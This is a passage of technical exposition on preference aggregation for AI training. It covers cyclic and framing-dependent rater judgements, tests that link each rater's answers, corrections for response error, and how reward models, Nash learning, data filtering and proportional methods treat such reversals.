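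Suppose one-third of raters rank A first, B second and C third. They always choose A over B and B over C, but they find A and C hard to compare and pick C a quarter of the time. Another third does the same with the ranking B, C, A, and the remaining third with C, A, B. The pooled shares choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A are then each 75%, although everyone has a transitive ranking. The minimum of 25% still holds, since each rater has a one in four chance of giving cyclic answers, but it doesn't establish that anyone has a cyclic view.

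For this explanation to work, people have to be less reliable when comparing their best and worst options than when comparing either with the one in between. That pattern seems strange for a rater who only counts households fed, but less strange for one who weighs several concerns. Si shows that if difficulty behaves like distance, so that two easy comparisons rule out a very hard third one, the limits return to 1 and 2. The cyclic answers might also come from raters who follow a steady principle that the questions didn't cover, such as the rater who favours whichever neighbourhood didn't get the last delivery.

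Si applied the stricter limits, 1 and 2, to the snack experiment, which had 31 people and 17 snacks, or 680 sets of three snacks. About 4% of these sets contained a majority cycle, but none fell outside the limits. In one cycle, M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. Consistent raters could produce these votes if 23 people's rankings agreed with two of the majorities and 8 people's agreed with one. The same votes would also result if 18 people held the cycle themselves and 13 held its reverse.

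Detecting a violation near a limit takes a large sample. In Si's simulations, 100 people each answered ten randomly chosen questions about three options. The test detected the violation almost every time when the true shares were about 75% each, 76% of the time when they were about 71%, and only 15% of the time when they were about 68%. Even with 500 people, it detected the violation at 68% only 37% of the time.

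### Why pooled figures cannot rule out inconsistency

There is also an upper limit on how many raters can be cyclic. People who hold the cycle accept all three statements, so they can't outnumber those who accept the least popular one. People who hold the reverse cycle reject all three, so they can't outnumber those who reject the most popular one. The most that can be cyclic in either direction is therefore:

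1 − (largest share − smallest share)

This limit reaches zero only when everyone accepts one statement and nobody accepts another, as when every rater prefers A to both B and C. When a single choice is presented twice, the upper limit reaches zero only when raters unanimously pick the same option both times. Questions about fair distribution that divide people will not produce figures like these, so the percentages can never rule out that some raters are inconsistent.

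The same pooled counts can fit very different numbers of people with cyclic preferences. In one of the series in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, 58 of 98 people preferred A to B, 40 preferred B to C and 61 preferred C to A. From these counts alone, anywhere from 0 to 77 people could have had cyclic preferences. The individual records show that fewer than 9% of the participants did.

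## What must be collected from each rater

The health study could report how many people had cyclic preferences because its records kept each person's answers together. Many feedback datasets can't be used this way. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping the raters' identifiers. Even where identifiers exist, each person may have given too few answers to reveal a cycle. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

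In widely used datasets, raters also seldom rate the same output twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to choose datasets in which the same person had rated similar prompts. Differences in raters' demographics, ideology and psychology explained almost none of the inconsistency they found, so collecting that information is a poor substitute for repeating questions.

### What two linked answers reveal

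In both example populations, two-thirds of raters preferred A to B, two-thirds preferred B to C, and two-thirds preferred C to A. One population consisted of three groups with consistent preferences, and the other entirely of people with cyclic answers. A developer can tell them apart by asking each rater all three questions and keeping each rater's answers together. Two questions per rater are enough to find the share of cyclic raters, but not to identify which raters they are.

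Take the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". Whichever ranking a consistent rater holds, exactly one of the three possible pairs of statements gets matching answers, meaning that the rater accepts both or rejects both. A cyclic rater gives the same answer to all three. If the developer picks two of the statements at random for each rater, a consistent rater's answers match a third of the time and a cyclic rater's always match. So if a share k of raters is cyclic:

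share of raters whose two answers match = (1 + 2k) / 3

In the consistent population, 33% of raters give matching answers, and in the cyclic population all of them do. If half the raters give matching answers, k is 25%.

Linked answers help in the same way when raters see two presentations of one choice. The developer can count how many raters switched in each direction instead of relying on upper and lower limits.

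### Telling types of rater apart

Ge and colleagues ask how few answers a developer needs from each rater to learn how preferences vary across a population. They describe each option by a list of numerical features, such as a food plan's total and the amount that reaches its worst-served area. They assume "linear utility", which means that each rater has a fixed weight for every feature and values an option at the weighted sum. The developer can choose any comparison and recruit as many raters as necessary.

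Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. Suppose we asked one rater about every possible direction in which two options can differ, and averaged the directions the rater favoured. By symmetry, that average would point in the same direction as the rater's weights. If we instead ask each question of a different rater, the same calculation gives the population's average weights, which are enough to work out any option's average utility.

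One comparison per rater can't measure how much raters differ, however. Imagine food plans that vary in how much they favour Near over Far and in how much of the food is fresh rather than tinned. In one population, half the raters care only about sending more food to Near and half only about sending more to Far. In another, nobody cares which neighbourhood gets the food, but half want it fresh and half want it tinned. The developer asks two questions:

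| Question | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much more for Near, slightly more fresh food | Much more for Far, slightly more tinned food |
| 2 | Much more for Near, slightly more tinned food | Much more for Far, slightly more fresh food |

Both questions split both populations evenly. But in the population divided over neighbourhoods, every rater picks P both times or Q both times, while in the population divided over fresh food, every rater picks P once and Q once. This difference matters to anyone who wants to avoid unequal outcomes, because a plan that favours Near would please half of the first population at the expense of the other half, while the second population wouldn't mind.

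Ge and colleagues prove that if each rater makes two comparisons, only one distribution of weights fits the answers once there are enough raters. To estimate the average and spread of the weights, the number of raters they can guarantee is sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. To estimate finer details, such as how common extreme weights are (the fourth moment), that number grows with about the fourteenth power of the number of features if each rater answers two questions, but only with the square if each answers four. Better methods might need fewer raters.

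A single graded answer can replace the two comparisons. If raters say whether they *strongly* prefer one plan, half the raters in the population divided over neighbourhoods will strongly prefer a plan that favours Near, while nobody in the other population will. Ge and colleagues prove that this works for almost any threshold of "strongly", but they don't establish how many raters are needed.

The theorem separates types of rater but does not test whether any rater is consistent. An appendix lets raters answer with some randomness, but their weights stay fixed. Suppose every rater favours Near when the form lists households fed, and Far when it lists households left without food. If each rater gets one version at random for both questions, both of that rater's answers favour the same neighbourhood. The method then finds two opposed groups of equal size, even though all the raters respond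 to the wording in the same way.

The assumption that the developer can choose questions freely is easier to satisfy with food plans, which a charity can write as it likes, than with a language model's responses. Even with food plans, the developer may have to ask about plans that differ only slightly in order to isolate one feature, and people answer such questions less reliably.

### Choosing among three options

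With three options, one answer per rater can be enough to recover the distribution of preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) applies this result from a 2012 economics paper to AI training.

Suppose half the raters want more food for Near and half want more for Far. Each scores their favourite plan 2, an equal split 0 and the plan that favours the other neighbourhood −2. Under the version of Bradley-Terry for several options, the pool chooses each of the two unequal plans 44% of the time and the equal split 12% of the time. Raters with no preference would choose each plan a third of the time. If raters compared only two of the plans, either group would split 50–50, so the disagreement is visible only when they choose among all three.

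The proof requires linear utilities, options that vary enough in every feature, and raters whose preferences are unrelated to the questions they get. It also assumes that the list of options does not change how a rater values each one. If raters tend to pick the middle option because it looks like a compromise, the equal split will gain votes and the pool will look less divided than it is.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each answered one question. When their method learned from three-way choices, it matched the choices of both opposed types 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% when it learned from pairs. Models trained with the true personality labels matched them 76% and 77% of the time. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better. Three-way questions therefore helped a little where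 the theory predicts, but far less than knowing each user's personality.

Many varied pairwise answers from one person can also reveal that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. This is consistent with Ge and colleagues, whose two answers per rater describe the population but leave most individuals' weights unknown.

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that pooled pairs can't reveal both how large each group is and what it prefers, whatever the sample size. If 60% of answers favour plan B, everyone might choose it 60% of the time, or half the raters might choose it 90% of the time and the other half 30%. In a simulation with two groups that held opposing preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model fitted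 the pool well but had about eight times as much squared error when predicting choices within each group. Its weights fell nearly to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the raters had almost no preferences.

The paper proposes that developers disclose the make-up of the groups, the estimated preferences within each one, how much the data leave undetermined, and how strongly the results depend on the assumed mixture. These disclosures would make it harder to mistake a good overall fit for agreement, but a developer who kept no record of who answered would have little to report. Group figures also wouldn't show whether individual raters reverse their own judgements.

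### What repeating a question adds

Aiyer and Shao drop the assumption of linear utilities, and one comparison per rater is then no longer enough to determine even the average utility. They credit this finding to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose B ninety-nine times out of a hundred. If each rater answers once, A gets 54% of the votes. But in Bradley-Terry scores, each rater in the majority favours A by 2.2 points and each rater in the minority favours B by 4.6, so B is about half a point ahead on average. The vote shares would be the same if every rater chose A 54% of the time, but A would then be ahead on average.

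Asking each rater the same question twice distinguishes the two pools. In the divided pool, 88% of raters repeat their answer, compared with about 50% in the uniform pool. Ge and colleagues need only one answer from each rater because they give every rater's weights the same overall size, which rules out a minority that cares much more strongly than everyone else.

Aiyer and Shao calculate how many repeats are needed in the worst case, which depends on the smallest gap in average utility the developer wants to detect. With a good method, the number grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, so making the gap ten times smaller adds a fixed number of repeats. They prove that no method can do fundamentally better. With the obvious approach of averaging each rater's best-fitting score, the same change can multiply the number of repeats by a hundred. One of their methods sets the number of repeats at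 random, and in one set of simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per rater and task.

This result also assumes that each rater's preferences are fixed and that repeated answers are independent. A rater who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it will look more certain than they are, so the method will overestimate the strength of their preference.

### A procedure for testing raters

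None of these theorems tells a developer whether a particular reversal comes from individuals. The following procedure is designed to find out:

1. Give each rater a code and store it with every answer, along with the time and the version of the question.
2. For a suspected cycle, ask each rater about all three pairs. For a suspected frame reversal, show each rater both presentations, separated by a delay, and choose at random which comes first.
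3. Repeat some questions unchanged, after the same delay.
4. Randomise the order of the questions and the position of the options.
5. After the last question, ask raters who reversed to explain the difference, or to resolve it if they think one answer was a mistake.

A developer could follow the larger kidney study, by Keswani and colleagues, for most of this. The researchers repeated questions across sessions, shuffled how the questions appeared, and asked everyone who finished all five sessions how they had decided. The developer would need to add the second presentation and the questions about reversals.

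### Allowing for mistakes

Some stable raters will appear to reverse because they make mistakes. Suppose every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A rater with a fixed preference appears to switch between two presentations if exactly one answer is wrong:

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 18%

Now suppose the rater ranks A first, B second and C third. The answers form a cycle if the rater gets only the comparison between A and C wrong, or gets only the other two wrong:

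(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9%

A rater who answers at random appears cyclic 25% of the time, because 2 of the 8 possible sets of answers are cycles.

An error rate of 10% is realistic. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites evidence that people give the same answer about 75–85% of the time when a choice between risky options is repeated, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 8–15%. The kidney studies found similarly inconsistent answers on hard cases.

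The developer doesn't have to guess the error rate, because the unchanged questions measure the retest rate directly. Under these assumptions, stable raters switch between presentations exactly as often as they change their answer to an identical question, and they appear cyclic half as often. Genuine reversals would make the observed rates higher. We can't simply subtract the expected rate, because mistakes also hide some real reversals, so the corrected estimates are:

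share who really switch = (observed switching − retest rate) / (1 − 2 × retest rate)

share who are really cyclic = (observed cycles − half the retest rate) / (1 − 2 × retest rate)

If 40% of raters switch between presentations and 18% change their answer when the same question is repeated (the retest rate), about 34% really switch. If 25% of raters give cyclic answers at the same retest rate, about 25% are really cyclic, because random errors create about as many cyclic answers as they hide. But if the retest rate is 50%, we would also see 25% cyclic answers if everyone were guessing.

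The formula can badly underestimate cycles when one pair is harder than the others. A rater who always answers correctly about A and B and about B and C, but guesses between A and C, appears cyclic half the time. The average retest rate over the three pairs would be about 17%, from which the formula predicts cycles only 8% of the time. The unchanged questions should therefore include every pair in the suspected cycle.

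Sample size also affects how precisely switching rates can be compared. If 100 raters each answer one unchanged question and one reworded question, and about 18% switch on each, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. With 1,000 raters, the margin is about 3 points.

### Whether switches run mainly one way

If mistakes are equally likely on both presentations, they produce as many switches from A to B as from B to A, even when most raters prefer A. The 19 to 1 split in the tax experiment was therefore evidence that the wording affected raters' choices.

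An imbalance in the direction of switches is weaker evidence that preferences changed if one presentation is more confusing. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, and all raters make mistakes 5% of the time on the clear presentation and 30% of the time on the confusing one. Then 23.5% choose A on the clear presentation and B on the confusing one, and 8.5% do the opposite. The imbalance is nearly three to one, although nobody's preference changed.

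Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, discuss this problem in research on gambles. Many people choose a sure payment over a larger uncertain one, but choose the larger one when the chances of winning each are cut in the same proportion. This violates expected utility theory. But cutting the chances also makes the options closer in value. Under one common model of error, people whose preferences fit the theory then make more mistakes on the second choice, which can produce the same pattern.

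They recommend a stricter test, in which an option counts as preferred only if it receives more than half of the choices, and a reversal counts only if the preferred option changes between the two questions. They prove that the test is unbiased under a wide range of models of error, some of which need additional assumptions. In a review of 143 studies, 78% had found evidence consistent with the effect. By the stricter test, 41% show it and 7% show its opposite. These are percentages of studies, not of individuals, and some of the variation in choices may come from differences between people. But they suggest that the stricter test removes many apparent reversals, though not all.

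A developer could apply the same test to each rater by asking every question several times and taking the majority answer. With a 10% error rate, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the share of stable raters who appear to switch falls from 18% to about 5%. With a 30% error rate, the majority of five answers is still wrong 16% of the time.

The direction of cycles is less informative than the direction of switches. A rater who ranks A first, B second and C third is nine times as likely to produce the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A", which takes one mistake, as its reverse, which takes two. If most raters share that ranking, their false cycles will run mainly in the first direction.

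Response times may also help, and a website can record them with almost no effort. *Time will tell* (2018) develops a way to infer preferences from noisy choices using response times, and suggests that they may show which of two frames produces choices closer to a person's true preferences.

### Interpreting the reversals that remain

| What the linked answers show | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
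| The pool has a cycle, but individuals are cyclic no more often than mistakes predict | Aggregation artifact |
| Individuals switch or cycle more often than mistakes predict | Individual-level reversal, or a value that the questions miss |
| Those reversals follow a principle that also predicts new answers | A value that the questions miss |
| Raters change nearly half their answers to identical questions | No settled view, or a very close call |

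*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, describes a study that used transitivity to check how reliable experts were. But a developer who discards every rater with cyclic judgements would also lose those who have an intelligible reason for their cycles, so it is worth asking raters for an explanation first.

Explanations can also show what a rater assumed. In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues note that people may decide inconsistently because they fill in missing information differently at different times. If a rater says "I thought Near had the last delivery", the developer learns which fact to add to the question.

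Asking for reasons can change the view the researcher is trying to measure. Two of the people interviewed changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked them why. The developer should keep the original answers and store the explanations separately. Also asking some raters who didn't reverse to explain their answers would make it less obvious that a reversal prompted the request, and would show how often people revise a consistent answer when asked to defend it.

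Ghafouri and colleagues identify a problem that repeating the question can't detect. Two raters may each answer consistently even though one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In judging food plans, one rater may consider which has the fairer result while another considers which the charity could most easily defend to its donors. Researchers can uncover these differences by interviewing raters about how they understood the question, or by checking statistically for questions that work differently in different groups.

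### Memory, fatigue and the wish to be consistent

Testing every question this way would be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a small set of repeated questions may give a useful signal, but they don't say how small the set can be.

Memory can distort the comparison between switching and the retest rate. Suppose that raters have stable preferences and make mistakes 10% of the time, but they recognise half of the unchanged questions and repeat their earlier answers. The retest rate falls from 18% to 9%. If they don't recognise the reworded questions, they still switch on 18% of those, and the formula wrongly gives about 11% as the share of raters who really reverse. Shuffling the details and including many other questions makes repeats harder to spot. A longer delay also helps, but it gives people more time to change their minds, so the unchanged and reworded questions need the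 same delay.

Fatigue has a similar effect if most of the reworded questions come late in a session, when raters make more mistakes. Participants also drop out of long studies. In the larger kidney study, 1,227 participants passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five, although the researchers paid $12 an hour. Those who stay to the end may be unusually patient or careful, so their retest rate may be lower than the whole pool's.

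Raters who notice that two questions are linked may make their answers agree, which hides the reversal. Randomising which form comes first provides a check, because raters can't adjust their first answer to match a question they haven't seen. Suppose 70% of raters choose plan A if their first form lists the households fed, but only 40% do if it lists the households left out. Apart from sampling error, the gap implies that at least 30% of raters would answer differently depending on which form they saw first. If only 20% switch when they see the other form, some raters are probably sticking to their first answer, and the paired answers understate the effect of the wording.

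## What training methods do with a reversal

A developer who never runs these tests must still choose a training method, and each method suits a reversal with a particular cause. The three-rater cycle shows how much the choice matters. One rater wants the largest total and ranks A, B, C; another favours the worst-off recipient and ranks B, C, A; the third wants the smallest gap and ranks C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

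### One score per option

The standard method gives all three allocations the same Bradley-Terry score, based on the raters' nine answers. In the idealised version of training, equal scores leave the model unchanged, so if it chose A 80% of the time before training, it still does afterwards.

Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted scores as those of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's answers. Here this user is indifferent, which would be a sensible target if the reversal were noise from raters who had no settled view and answered more or less at random. The method can't establish whether the reversal is noise, because raters who all gave cyclic answers could produce the same percentages and scores.

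The tie also depends on how often each pair is compared. Suppose the developer collects twice as many comparisons between A and B as between each of the other pairs, and the raters answer as before. The scores become about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B, an order that no rater holds. Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 Pew survey questions, again using estimated strengths of preference. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking, which the scores follow, in 306 questions and the top answer in 136.

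Other methods that score each option separately can't represent the cycle either. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no exact ties and the majority preferences contain no cycle, some set of scores matches all of those preferences.

### Cleaning the data

Some developers remove cycles before fitting the final scores. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons of chatbot answers from public datasets. They trained a "gold" reward model on comparisons that people had carefully verified, and used it to filter the rest. A comparison passed if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a group of language models acting as judges. Where labels formed cycles that contradicted the gold model, the filter either corrected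 them by swapping the preferred and rejected answers or gave them less weight.

The gold model also gives each option a single score. Suppose it ranks A, B, C, and the second check agrees.

| Rater's ranking | Answers that pass | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over B, B over C, A over C | None |
| B, C, A | B over C | C over A, B over A |
| C, A, B | A over B | C over A, C over B |

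The five answers that pass all fit the order A, B, C. If the developer flips the other four, the dataset looks as if it came from three people who maximised the total, and a Bradley-Terry model will fit it very well. If the gold model had ranked them C, B, A, the cleaned data would fit that order just as perfectly, even though nobody holds it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues list near ties, questions with more than one defensible answer, and conflicts between groups of annotators among the causes of cycles. But the filter applies the same test to every cycle, whatever its cause, which amounts to assuming that the labels are wrong.

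That assumption seems reasonable for most of their data. They estimate that about three-quarters of the comparisons had an objective answer, and more than 70% involved seeking information or writing code. If a label ranks broken code above working code, flipping it corrects a mistake. Human checkers agreed with 92% of the flipped labels, and adding flipped comparisons raised their best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. None of this supports flipping a majority's preference for C over A, because that preference is not a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

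If a single rater's answers form a cycle, the filter must reject at least one of them. This helps if the rater made a mistake, but if the rater wants three neighbourhoods to take turns, it removes part of the evidence for that principle. The researchers also discarded comparisons when an annotator couldn't decide, although undecided answers were informative in Flanigan and Si's simulations.

### Training that accepts cycles

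*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces scores for single options with a model that predicts, for any two responses, what share of raters would prefer the first. The developer then sets up a game between two policies, each of which assigns a probability to every possible response. In each round, both policies pick a response. A policy's payoff is the share of raters who prefer its response to the opponent's, or one half if the responses are the same. The developer trains the policies towards a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing on its own.

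Suppose a policy picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its expected payoff depends on what the opponent picks:

Against A: a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3

Against B: 2a/3 + b/2 + c/3

Against C: a/3 + 2b/3 + c/2

Both players have the same options and their payoffs add up to 1, so an equilibrium policy must have an expected payoff of at least one half against any opponent. Its payoffs against the three allocations add up to 3/2, because a + b + c = 1, so each must be exactly one half. The first line then gives b = c and the second gives a = c, so the only equilibrium policy picks each allocation one third of the time.

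In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this gives the game a unique equilibrium. The penalty also shifts the mixture towards the answers the original model tended to give, so the mixture is exactly one third each only if the original model was equally likely to give each of the three answers.

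The one-third mixture matches the three equal groups only by coincidence. Suppose 49 raters maximise the total, 49 favour the worst-off recipient and 2 want the smallest gap. The cycle remains, with A beating B by 51 to 49, B beating C by 98 to 2 and C beating A by 51 to 49. In a three-way cycle, each allocation's weight is proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. The equilibrium therefore picks A 96% of the time and B and C 2% each, although as many raters rank B first as rank A first.

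A cycle also doesn't guarantee a mixture. If we add an allocation D that gives the recipients 6, 9 and 12, its total is 27, its lowest share is 6 and its gap is 6. D therefore beats A and B two to one and C unanimously, so the equilibrium is always D, even though A, B and C still form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the equilibrium is a mixture if and only if no response beats every other by a majority.

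They also estimate how often cycles occur. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produce a cycle. More responses make cycles more likely and an overall majority winner rarer. With three raters, the chance of such a winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses makes it about ten times smaller. The proof allows for some responses being better than others, within fixed limits, but assumes that most raters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution.

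Liu, Long and colleagues see the mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences. That interpretation depends on their further assumption that every rater has a strict ranking. The game uses only the pooled percentages, so training would produce the same mixture from the earlier population in which every rater gave cyclic answers. The model's varied output would then appear to preserve the preferences of three groups that did not exist.

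If the raters wanted three neighbourhoods to take turns, the same mixture would come closer to what they valued. Each neighbourhood would get a third of the deliveries in the long run. But the model would pick at random, regardless of the delivery history, so one time in three it would send a delivery to the same neighbourhood as the previous one.

Comparing policies instead of single outcomes can even produce a cycle from one consistent rater. The original paper has an example with numbers, which is easy to restate in households fed. On any given day, each of three routines feeds one of three numbers of households, with equal probability:

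| Routine | Households fed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40 or 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 10, 60 or 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 50 or 70 | 50 |

A rater who always prefers the larger number prefers a random day of routine 1 to a random day of routine 2 in five cases out of nine. The same rater prefers routine 2 to routine 3, and routine 3 to routine 1, equally often. This cycle arises without any disagreement or mistake, because each comparison records only which number is larger, not by how much.

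*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes a newer method that keeps scores but adds a term for cycles. The log-odds of each preference are the difference between two scores plus this circular term. For the three-rater cycle, the scores are equal, so the circular term alone gives each majority preference log-odds of about 0.69. The method improved results on a reward-model benchmark, by 1.23% with one small language model. But the circular term would be identical whether the cycle came from pooling three groups or from confusion within individual raters.

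### Training by type of rater

If the developer believes that the raters fall into groups, it is natural to train a model for each group. Chidambaram and colleagues do this without knowing which raters belong to which group, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess about what each group prefers and estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group. It then retrains each group's model, giving more weight to the raters who probably belong to that group, and repeats both steps until the results settle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this approach to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one.

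When one model has to serve everyone, they combine the types' models by minimax regret. A type's regret is how much worse it does under the combined model than under its own, and they choose the combination that makes the largest regret as small as possible. Suppose each of our three raters values a first choice at 2, a second choice at 1 and a third choice at 0. Under any mixture of A, B and C, the three regrets add up to 3. The largest regret therefore can't be less than 1, and picking each allocation a third of the time makes it exactly 1.

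The procedure's results for inconsistent raters depend on how many answers each rater gave. If every rater answers all three pairs and each rater's answers stay linked, the procedure can recover the three types. It can also detect a pool of cyclic raters, because equal scores fit a cyclic set of answers best, so every type would come out indifferent. If each rater answers only one pair, the procedure has only the pooled percentages to fit. Three types with strict rankings fit those percentages better than one indifferent type, so the procedure will find three types even if every rater is cyclic.

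Forced choices cause a similar problem. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether recorded disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, answers people gave only because the form had no other option, or both. If undecided raters flip a coin, half pick A and half pick B. With only one answer per rater, the results look the same as those from a population with two opposed types. Shirali and colleagues point out that identifying types requires additional assumptions and that expectation-maximisation has no guarantees.

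*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, a method that avoids sorting raters into types. It aims to choose each option about as often as raters rank it first. Pooled comparisons set an upper limit on the share of raters who rank an option first. If the options are A, B and C, anyone who ranks A first must prefer it to both B and C, so the share of such raters can't exceed the percentage who prefer A to B or the percentage who prefer A to C, whichever is smaller. The method calculates this limit for every option, then divides each limit by the sum of the limits to set how often it chooses that option.

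For the three-rater cycle, each limit is one third and the limits add up to 1, so the method picks each allocation a third of the time. With groups of other sizes, the methods give very different results. The last column uses the same uneven groups as the Nash example, and the two middle rows leave out the penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Method | Three equal groups | Groups of 49, 49 and 2 |
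|---|---|---|
| One score per option | Same as the original model | B almost always, if training is strong |
| Nash learning | One third each | A 96%, B 2%, C 2% |
| Rater types with minimax regret | One third each | One third each |
| Population-proportional alignment | One third each | A 49%, B 49%, C 2% |

Population-proportional alignment matches the group sizes exactly here, but it can't always, because different sets of rankings can produce the same pooled percentages. If we add allocation D, two of the three raters rank D first and one ranks A first. The limits are one third for A, one third for B, zero for C and two-thirds for D, so the method picks D half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, even though nobody ranks B first.

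Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both give every first choice at least a minimum fraction of its proportional share and always pick a majority winner when there is one. They measured the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The standard method and Nash learning both beat a random choice of film in about 77% to 78% of comparisons, but gave no weight to at least one film that some people ranked first. The proportional method won 60% of comparisons but gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share.

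The method also assumes that each rater has a strict ranking. If every rater's preferences were cyclic, nobody would have a first choice, but the limits would still be one third each, and the model would represent three groups of supporters who don't exist.

### The cost of a wrong choice

Gölz and colleagues measure how much utility raters can lose under a method, assuming that the raters have stable preferences. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number β sets how sharply raters respond to differences in utility. At β = 5, a rater who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the first about 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that raters may get only half the average utility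 they could have had.

If each rater makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. To see why, suppose 20% of raters value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly evenly, because the minority's strong preference makes its votes only a little more reliable than a weaker preference would. The special option is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but nothing in the pooled votes points to it. *The Sign Estimator* finds a related fault in the standard method, which gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones.

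Nash learning achieves this best possible guarantee. Its policy gets at least half the votes against any permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, and it couldn't do that if its own average utility were too far below that policy's. The standard one-score method has a worse guarantee. At β = 5, its distortion is somewhere between 2.5 and 6.4 when there is no limit on how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

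When the developer limits that drift, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose most of the data compares A with C or B with C, but the limit lets the model choose C only rarely. The scores of A and B then mainly reflect how each did against C, although the model mostly has to choose between A and B. A tiny minority that prefers B to C can push B's score above A's, even if A gives far more utility on average. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the standard method can do when the compared responses come from the model the developer is training.

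The bounds allow for random mistakes, but only the kind that Bradley-Terry describes, in which people choose less consistently when the options are close in utility. If raters value Near above Far on one form but below it on another, they have no fixed utilities, and it is unclear what average the developer should maximise.

Shirali and colleagues ask what it would take to reach the highest average utility. They assume that the developer knows every type of rater and gets an answer from each type on every comparison. Direct methods, such as direct preference optimisation, can then be consistent, which means they find the best policy given enough data. But the consistent method that Shirali and colleagues propose learns only from comparisons on which all the types agree. They prove that with more than three types, every consistent direct method must discard the comparisons on which types disagree.

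Cases where all raters agree can be used to estimate their average difference in score between two options, even when their preferences conflict. Suppose three types of rater choose A over B 80%, 80% and 10% of the time. They all choose A in 6.4% of cases and all choose B in 3.6%. The ratio, about 1.8, equals the product of the three types' odds, so we can calculate their average difference in score from it. But the method has to discard the other 90% of cases. For three raters who never waver, like those in our cycle, every comparison splits two to one and the method would have no data.

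In an experiment with three types of simulated rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length answers respectively, the consistent method ranked answers correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for standard direct training. The researchers obtained the consistent method's data by resampling the simulated raters' choices until all three types agreed, which would be hard to do with people.

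They suggest two less wasteful alternatives. If the developer knows which pairs of answers came from the same person, it can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct the standard method. Or it can train a reward model for each type of rater and relabel the data with the models' average scores. This wastes nothing, but the developer has to train and store several models and know each rater's type. If the supposed types only reflect which form each rater saw, the developer would be averaging the effects of two wordings.

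## Whether repairing an aggregate differs from overriding a person

A developer can remove a reversal by changing the rule that combines the answers or by changing the answers themselves. Changing the rule leaves every rater's answer in the dataset, but the developer must explain why the new rule treats the raters more fairly than the old one. Flipping or deleting an answer removes that person's actual answer from the dataset, so the developer needs evidence that the person made a mistake by their own standards, such as misreading a form, and didn't merely disagree with most other raters.

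Suppose a rater prefers plan B and the charity adopts plan A. If the rater lost a vote, the record still shows that they preferred B, and they can argue that the vote was unfair. If the developer flipped their answer, the record shows them supporting A, so readers won't know they objected.

### A new rule still determines who prevails

An outvoted rater may reply that they lose either way. In the five-rater example, a majority vote disappoints the two people who favour the worst-off recipient, and the Borda count disappoints the three who maximise the total. A developer who can see the rankings could choose whichever rule produces the winner they prefer.

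An aggregation rule can leave every rater's answer unchanged and still give those answers no influence on the result. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imposed rule, which always returns an order that someone fixed in advance.

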